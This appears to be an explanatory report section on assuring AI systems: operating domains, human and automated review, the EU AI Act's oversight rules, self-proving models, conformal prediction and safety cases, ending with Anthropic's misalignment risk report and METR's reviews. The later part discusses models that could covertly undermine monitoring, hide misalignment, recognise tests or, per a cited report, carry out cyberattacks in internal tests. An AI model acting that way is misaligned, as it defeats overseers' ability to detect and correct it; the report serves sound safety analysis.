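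The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applied the same idea to individual components in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. Under the guidance, a developer should list each learned component's operating conditions and their ranges, show that the training and test data cover them, and monitor whether the component stays within them in use. *GURU* (2026) describes this guidance as placing learned components in a development process with independent verification. It also reports that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still working on a joint standard for that process in late 2026, so developers don't yet have an agreed way to show compliance.

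Covering a domain takes a lot of data. If ten conditions such as light, speed and visibility each have five ranges, there are nearly ten million combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is at most 1% in each combination would take 300 tests per combination, or about 2.9 billion in total. Developers therefore have to assume that performance changes smoothly between combinations, but this assumption can fail for neural networks.

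It is also hard to tell when a system has left its domain. Position, speed and time of day are easy to check, because ordinary instruments measure them. Checking a condition such as "no heavy rain" requires a judgement, often by a network that works worse in heavy rain. The system has no check for conditions that the designers left off the list, such as wildfire smoke.

Developers can train a detector to flag unfamiliar inputs of any kind, but when such inputs are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one trip in a thousand leaves the domain, and the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 trips, it catches 95 of the 100 that leave and raises 999 false alarms. More than nine alarms in ten are false, and if the car pulls over for each one, the stops themselves become a hazard. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more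 of the real departures.

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples without assumptions about what the unfamiliar ones look like. This is because an unfamiliar situation can produce inputs that look ordinary. For example, a road with black ice can look the same to a camera as a wet one. Detection is possible under suitable assumptions, but someone has to justify them for the place where the system will run.

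A car that detects it has left its declared domain still needs a safe way to stop. If it drives into sudden fog, it is already outside that domain when the detector responds. This fallback therefore has to work in a margin beyond the domain's edge, so the developer must test it in conditions where the main system is not supposed to drive.

### What general-purpose agents give up

General-purpose AI agents are useful because they accept almost any request and can act in many ways, including by writing and running new programs. Such an agent has no short list of inputs like the five numbers in ACAS Xu, and no table of right answers. Its domain is hard to state, and restricting the agent to a stated domain excludes most of what makes it useful.

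Developers can still restrict an agent's access. Suppose an assistant reads a company's email, and the operating system lets it send messages to only three addresses. Engineers could prove that no message reaches any other address, whatever the model computes, because the proof concerns only the program that controls sending. They can base such a proof on a kernel like seL4. The guarantee also holds if developers replace the model with a newer one.

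The proof doesn't show that the messages are true, or that they leave out things the three recipients shouldn't know. It can also easily stop holding when the agent gets more freedom. If the agent may open any web page, it can send out a secret by including it in the address of the page it requests. To guarantee confidentiality, the developer would have to block the web or limit it to a few fixed pages, and the agent could then no longer research a question for its user. Users might accept this restriction for an agent that handles medical records, but probably not for one they bought to plan their travel.

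In engineering, agents can remain more useful because trusted calculations already exist. *GURU* applies the Simplex idea to a hierarchy of AI agents. The agents make proposals, a validated program such as an orbit calculator or a collision-avoidance algorithm provides the trusted result, and a set of rules determines which to use. An agent can then suggest an unusual path for a spacecraft without anyone having to trust its arithmetic. This works only for questions the validated program covers, so the agent's advice on whether the mission is worth flying remains unchecked.

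Many other tasks have no such program. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for agents that change a company's cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce that no change goes ahead without approval, but it can give only probabilistic assurance that a change makes sense, because that depends on what the company wants, which no formula captures. The usual fallback, doing nothing, is not always safe here either. If the gate blocks an agent that has moved half the records from one database to another, the company may be left with two incomplete databases. An operator can avoid this by requiring every change to be reversible, but then cannot use the agent for deletions, payments or messages to customers.

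## Adding human and automated oversight

When part of a system's behaviour remains unproved, the operator can have a person, another AI model or an ordinary program check each output before it takes effect. The value of this check depends on the share of bad outputs it catches, the share of good ones it wrongly flags, and how common bad outputs are.

### What a reviewer catches

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, 100 of which are bad, and a reviewer catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The reviewer reduces the number of bad outputs that get through from 100 to 5. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good outputs, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If someone spends five minutes checking each alarm, finding the 95 bad outputs takes about 840 hours.

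In a test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, 99% of the same reviewer's alarms would be real, but such a test is a poor guide to the workload in deployment. If only one output in 10,000 is bad, half the alarms would be real only if the reviewer wrongly flagged no more than about one in 10,500 good outputs.

A second reviewer can reduce either kind of error, depending on who can stop an output. The table gives averages for two reviewers with the rates above who make mistakes independently.

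| Arrangement | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 | 9,999 |
| Two reviewers, and either can stop an output | 0.25 | 19,898 |
| Two reviewers, and both must object | 9.75 | 100 |

Reviewers' misses may not be independent. Suppose four of the 100 bad outputs look harmless to everybody, and each of two reviewers also misses one of the other 96 at random. Each reviewer still catches 95%, but an average of 4.01 bad outputs get past both, compared with 0.25 if their misses were independent. Ten more reviewers would still miss the same four. In general, if each reviewer misses a share p of bad outputs and their misses have correlation ρ, the share missed by both is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 5%, this is 0.25% when ρ is 0, 2.6% when ρ is 0.5, and 5% when ρ is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

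Reviewers probably tend to fail on the same difficult cases, as programmers do when they write separate versions of a program. Two AI models that learned from similar data may also share blind spots. The 95% is also an average over past errors, so it may not hold for new kinds of error or for a system whose outputs have become harder to judge.

### People who see the machine's answer

A person who reviews an AI system's answer usually sees it before forming their own, which can make the person's errors depend on the system's. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The second error matters when an automated reviewer checks outputs before a person does, because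 the person may assume that any bad outputs it passed are safe.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

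| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares these readings with those given right suggestions, not with unaided readings, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping the radiologists. The product was also imaginary, and a 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital would accept. It is unclear which way the high error rate biases the result, since readers could become more suspicious when errors are frequent and stop looking when they are rare.

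The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which participants gave their own interpretation before seeing the AI's. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. By these figures, the feedback improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Committing to an answer first may have protected the participants, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

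Improving average accuracy doesn't make people good at catching the machine's mistakes, which is the purpose of a safety review. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less. If a reviewer did the same in the example above, 50 bad outputs would pass instead of 5. The study contrasts this with a 2025 finding by Küper and colleagues that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists may have had better grounds for disagreeing because they were specialists judging images in their own field.

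That would fit with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, which reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check independently. Human review is then weakest on the difficult cases where an operator most wants it. According to the same review, explaining the answers doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

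### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments nevertheless rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe it and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by making them seem supervised.

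One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the fairness dispute, when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the tool, so it required a written warning to judges and relied on their discretion to weigh the score properly. If judges cannot tell which scores are wrong, these safeguards make the tool easier to keep using without fixing it. Green adds that oversight rules shift blame onto the employee who approved an algorithm's output and away from the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it.

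The evidence on automation bias supports a weaker version of the first flaw. Küper's dermatologists distinguished right advice from wrong, so oversight can work for some people on some tasks. But there is little basis for a policy that relies on oversight without measuring whether it works. Better training and interfaces may help, though Green doubts that they can make up for a bad algorithm.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. It gives people who lose a benefit someone to appeal to, and it makes someone answerable for the decision. These are good reasons to keep a reviewer who has the time, information and authority to overrule the system. A clerk who has two minutes per case, and whose manager questions every disagreement with the system, can't offer a real appeal or fairly be blamed for the decision.

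Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Amsterdam came close to applying the first step when it abandoned its welfare model after a pilot, even though the Algorithm Register lists three staff steps between a flag and a decision. However, a public hearing can become a formality as easily as a caseworker's signature can. Approval before deployment also cannot catch a mistake in an individual case a year later, so an agency may need both institutional oversight and human review of individual cases.

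### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. They can be built into the system or left to the organisation that uses it. The people in charge must be able to:

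- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

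The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm one false match in 400. Two officers comparing the same blurred picture with the same suggested face will probably do worse. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

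None of this sets a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A provider could therefore supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without showing that anyone uses the button at the right time. A regulator could close much of this gap by asking for results from a test where overseers review a realistic mix of good and bad outputs.

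Article 14 does not apply to any system yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left its wording alone but postponed it:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
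| The same, if meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendments also narrow the reach of Article 14. They move machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act, including this article, does not apply directly, because machinery law is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety law gives equivalent protection and can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14.

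### Why a weaker checker can be enough

The theoretical case for oversight is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, in terms of a *prover* that has exponential time to find a short proof and a verifier that has polynomial time to check it.

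An *interactive proof* also lets the verifier ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. He can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical he can only guess, and will be right half the time. If his claim were false, he would have only a one in 1,048,576 chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

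The coin is essential because, if she followed a pattern he knew, he could answer correctly even if the balls were identical. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on checking hardware and software models, notes that interaction adds power only if the verifier uses randomness.

Formally, an interactive proof is complete if some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim with a probability above a small limit s. This completeness is weaker than the kind defined at the start of the report, because the verifier may reject a true claim if the prover argues for it badly.

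In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). That class includes all of NP and probably many much harder problems. But the theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing time, so some of these proofs may be impossible to produce in practice.

### Models that prove each answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to learned models. A test score measures how often a model is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed verifier that people have written and proved sound. Amit and colleagues measure the model's verifiability, the share of inputs on which it succeeds.

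They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the model proves it by supplying the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that none is greater, because any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides their difference, which is 53. A claim of 51 fails the first check. A claim of 1 passes it but fails the second whatever numbers the model supplies, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero. It needs no questions here and does less work than finding the answer would take.

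Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right | Right and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

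The best self-proving model is right slightly less often than the ordinary one, but its user knows which answers to rely on. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 960, all correct, and rejects 14 wrong ones and 26 correct ones the model failed to prove. Training time depended heavily on the method. The reward stage took over a month on one graphics processor, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

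Unlike a reviewer's catch rate, soundness holds for every input and every prover. A reviewer who catches 95% of past errors may catch none of the errors that a hostile system chooses, whereas no choice of false claim can raise the chance of acceptance above s on a single attempt. If a system may submit proofs until one succeeds, 100 attempts can raise the chance to almost 100 × s, so s has to be small enough to allow for repeated attempts.

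The experiment only demonstrates the method, since a short program can compute greatest common divisors without error. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with the current method, its own model. Amit and colleagues note that it has since become common to train large language models by rewarding answers that a program accepts. But a model trained this way doesn't necessarily supply a proof with each answer once it is deployed, and without a proof the user can rely only on the model's average accuracy.

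### Verifiers that learn

Most tasks have no hand-written verifier, so researchers have tried training one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies protocols in which both the prover and the verifier are learned models. This widens the range of tasks but usually gives up the proof of soundness. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a language model not yet trained as a checker judged a solution to a packing problem "incorrect", then wrote that the student's answer of 6 was right and the reasoning consistent with a known result. Training made the checker's feedback more coherent in the paper's examples, but coherent feedback can still be wrong.

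A learned verifier can be guaranteed never to accept faulty reasoning, under the strong assumption that the candidate verifiers include a correct one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method that keeps every candidate that agrees with the training examples and accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The training examples never rule out the correct verifier, so the method never accepts anything that verifier would reject. However, the method may reject a lot of good reasoning, and for ordinary language nobody knows whether the candidates include a correct verifier.

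Using a person as the verifier has a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, and that an earlier version of its own approach assumed the rounds of questioning were independent. In the ball example, 20 rounds are convincing because each has a fresh coin toss. But someone who misunderstands a model's argument in the first round may misunderstand it the same way in all 20, in which case the extra rounds add little.

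### What has to be formal

A sound verifier for a model's answers requires an exact form for the question, an exact rule for which answers are right, and a checking procedure proven to enforce that rule. The procedure must also run on a machine that the model cannot alter. The task of finding a greatest common divisor meets all these conditions. A request for good medical advice does not, because it has no exact rule for which answers are right, and further questioning cannot supply one.

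Software lies in between because people can state some of its requirements exactly, such as never crashing, but not others. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) argues that machine-checked proofs are one of the few safeguards that can keep pace with AI-written code, but its methods only help produce code that is proved to meet a specification already written. Run-time monitors with a fallback need less to be specified formally because they check only a narrow physical rule, such as a stopping distance.

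An operator can often split a task in the same way. An AI model that plans a trip can supply everything a program needs to check that the flights connect and the total cost stays within budget. Enjoyment has no formal definition, so a person has to judge whether the traveller will enjoy the trip, preferably before seeing the model's rating.

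## Partial guarantees and safety cases

When a developer cannot prove the full specification, it may still be possible to prove part of it. A *partial guarantee* weakens a full one in at least one of three ways:

- It replaces certainty with a probability. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies pictures with a small chance of error.
- It replaces every case with the average case, so a system can meet it while failing a particular person every time.
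- It adds an assumption about the world. In Guaranteed Safe AI, a bound on harm holds only if the world model is accurate.

Conformal prediction weakens the guarantee in all three ways. In exchange, it works for any model, however large or opaque.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The usual version needs a trained model and some *calibration cases*, which have known right answers and were not used in training. Suppose a model estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis from a photograph of a rash. The developer has 99 calibration cases and wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

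1. For each calibration case, compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis.
2. Take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, output every diagnosis that scores no worse, which here means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives eczema 55%, psoriasis 30% and ringworm 15%, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

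The guarantee assumes that the 100 patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set misses that diagnosis only if the diagnosis's score is among the ten worst, which has a probability of 10%.

With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the calibration score ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer, and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives it as between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 91%.

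The proof gives a poor model the same guarantee as a good one, but the poor model's sets are larger. If a model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses at random, its sets would have to contain about nine of them.

Strict targets need a lot of data. With fewer than nine calibration cases, conformal prediction can meet a 90% target only by outputting every possible answer. A target of one error in a million takes at least 999,999 cases. As with the rule of three, the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the target error rate.

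The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The true coverage of a particular cut-off is typically within about three percentage points of 90% with 99 calibration cases, and within 0.3 points with 9,999.

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. Suppose the prediction sets cover half of the hard cases and 94.4% of the easy ones. Overall coverage is then 90% when 10% of cases are hard, but only 77% when 40% are hard. An attacker who chooses the inputs can reduce coverage further.

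### Coverage for groups and individuals

Suppose the 99 calibration patients are 90 adults and 9 children, and the model's error on every child is larger than its error on any adult. The 90th smallest error is then the largest adult error, so the sets would have missed the right diagnosis for every child in the calibration data. If this pattern continues and children make up 10% of new patients, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of patients overall but for none of the children.

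A patient would prefer a prediction that is reliable for people exactly like her. Vladimir Vovk and, separately, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) states the result for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If a method guarantees that its intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time for almost every combination of patient characteristics, whatever the distribution of the data, then the intervals have infinite average length wherever exact combinations never repeat.

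To see why, suppose the characteristics include measurements so precise that no calibration patient exactly matches the new one. The data then cannot reveal whether people exactly like her respond as others do. Their blood pressure might fall by 12 points or, as far as the data can show, by 500. The method receives the same data either way, so its interval must include each of these numbers, and every other number, at least 90% of the time. A method can meet this requirement by outputting every possible number 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time, but such output is useless.

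The theorem relies on allowing every possible distribution. If similar patients respond similarly, a method can approach individual coverage as it gets more data, but somebody has to justify assuming that they do.

A more modest aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. A developer can achieve this by setting the overall target at 99.5%. The intervals then miss 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients all belong to one group of 10%, they make up only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better than this simple one. They consider its intervals too wide to be satisfactory, but the width depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, the 99.5% interval is 43% wider than the 95% one, which many users could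 accept. If the model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the interval may be too wide to use.

### Guarantees for named groups

Developers can do better by naming the groups in advance. If the groups do not overlap, each can have its own calibration cases and its own cut-off. If they do overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a cut-off for each named group and give each patient the largest cut-off among their groups. Suppose the cut-offs are 4 points of blood pressure for all patients, 5 for women and 7 for people under 25. A 22-year-old woman then gets an interval of 7 points either side of the prediction. Every member of a group gets at least that group's cut-off, so the guarantee holds for each named group. The drawback is that people who also belong to a hard-to-predict group get wider intervals.

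The list of groups can't grow without limit. Barber and colleagues measure its complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of patients that the groups can divide in every possible way. When the VC dimension is far below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, the intervals are close to the best that this kind of method can achieve. When the groups can make every possible division of almost any set of patients more than twice as large as the dataset, guaranteeing coverage for only those groups has no advantage over guaranteeing it for every group of their size.

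Data can run out much sooner if the developer wants a separate cut-off for every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and 99 calibration cases for each would add up to about 101,000 cases. Setting cut-offs only for single characteristics takes far fewer cases, but it can leave a combination such as young migrant women without coverage.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a similar guarantee for probabilities in 2018, called *multicalibration*. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list. Their method looks for a group in which the scores are wrong and corrects them. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% chance of default for a group of young women, and 40% of them default. If they make up 2% of all applicants, raising their scores by 10 percentage points lowers the model's mean squared error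 by 0.1² × 0.02 = 0.0002. The mean squared error of a probability is between 0 and 1, so the developer can make at most 5,000 corrections of this size. However, finding the next group to correct can be computationally hard. Multicalibration also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

### Filtering a language model's claims

A language model can give so many answers that listing all the plausible ones is rarely useful. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto therefore adapted conformal prediction in 2024 to delete doubtful claims from a single answer. Their method splits the answer into claims, gives each a risk score, and keeps only the claims that score below a cut-off.

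To set the cut-off from 99 calibration questions, the developer finds the lowest risk score among the false claims in each answer, then takes the tenth smallest of these 99 scores. An answer with no false claims ranks above all those that have any. If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, the filter removes every false claim from its answer with at least 90% probability. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and an answer has five claims with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the user sees only the first three.

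An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so the method is useful only if it keeps enough of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that it kept most of the original text with guarantees of 80% to 90%.

Deleting claims is riskier in a chain of reasoning, because later steps may depend on a deleted one. In 2025 Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues required each remaining step to be correct and to follow from the earlier steps that were kept. On mathematical problems they met this requirement for 90% of answers while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a function to score the steps together, instead of using the maximum, sum or average of their separate scores. It reports coverage at or just above every target level.

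These results show that the guarantee holds when the test questions resemble the calibration questions. But a 90% guarantee is weak for many uses. A medical service that answers 1,000 questions a day could give about 100 answers a day that contain a false claim. A 99.9% target would reduce this to about one, but the filter would have to delete many more true claims.

The average can also hide differences between questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that easy prompts may get more coverage than the target and hard ones less, and that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions. It instead requires the target coverage on average for chosen features of the prompt, a compromise similar to the one for named groups.

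The guarantee also depends on how false claims are identified. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that another language model could judge whether a reference text supports each claim. The guarantee then applies to the judge's verdicts. If the judge overlooks a false claim in 5% of answers, a 90% guarantee ensures only that at least 85% of answers are free of false claims.

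### What a safety case contains

A partial guarantee usually covers one property of one component, but an operator has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument that connects evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear industry uses them too.

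Suppose a hospital wants to show that an AI assistant for writing emails will leak a patient's record in at most one in 1,000 emails. The hospital can divide this claim into three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send messages to only three outside addresses | A proof about the program that controls sending | The real computer may differ from the model in the proof |
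| At most one message in 1,000 to these addresses contains a record | 3,000 sampled messages with no record in them | Later messages may be different |
| The assistant has no other way to release a record | A review by the hospital's engineers | The engineers may have overlooked something, such as a shared calendar |

The argument is that the main claim follows if all three claims are true. The case combines a proof, a test and a judgement, and a reviewer can challenge each separately. Engineers call a reason for doubt a *defeater*, and a good safety case lists the known defeaters with a reply to each.

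Suppose the hospital thinks the three claims have a 1%, 5% and 10% chance of being wrong. The main claim then has at least an 84% chance of being right, since the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 16%. Removing all doubt about the proof would raise that minimum only to 85%. The hospital would gain more by looking for other ways records could get out.

AI companies have recently begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each gain in capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's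 *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases by November and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

Some of the evidence for such a case is easy to test. For example, OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an auditor could check this by timing it. It is much harder to show that someone would notice a dangerous model in time to give the order.

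### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this approach to two of the company's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. One part concerns *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The company argues for eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

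The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine monitoring without being caught. Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and did not find it, which is weak evidence if a model can hide its misalignment. Suppose that before any checks, a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the checks would reveal such a model 95% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would reveal it 30% of the time.

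*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated it very low in February 2026, but raised the rating to low in August after its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

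METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

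This reason for the same conclusion is much less reassuring, because an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with every improvement, while a safeguard may still work on the next model. Anthropic would need either new evidence of limited capability for each stronger model or better evidence for its safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

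METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that AI could automate research so successfully that it leads to a catastrophe. It reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing response to one question as a "no".

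In its August report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, which is its threshold for this risk, but it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had much more access this time, including to a private version of the report and other internal data.

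### Confirmation bias and false precision

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for this reason, and argues that analysts should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the case had become a paperwork exercise that missed the main dangers.

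Multiplying failure rates can make a weak safety argument look precise. If each of three safeguards misses 1% of dangerous actions, the multiplication suggests that all three will miss only one dangerous action in a million. But safeguards can share weaknesses, as reviewers and separately written programs do, and the true rate may then be far higher.

Using words instead of numbers avoids false precision but makes the claims harder to check. A reader can tell that Anthropic's rating rose from "very low" to "low", but not by how much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside investigators should spend less time checking structured safety cases and more time producing their own evidence, and should publish as much of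 it as they can.

Defenders of safety cases usually argue that they force a developer to state its assumptions, so that others can challenge them. METR's reviews support this. Because Anthropic had written down its argument instead of only stating that the risk was low, METR could identify the miscounted survey response and separate the evidence about capabilities from the evidence about safeguards. Anthropic also lists ways its argument could fail, including that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often.

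The defence works only if someone outside the company can see the evidence and has a reason to look for mistakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but can't check METR's conclusions.

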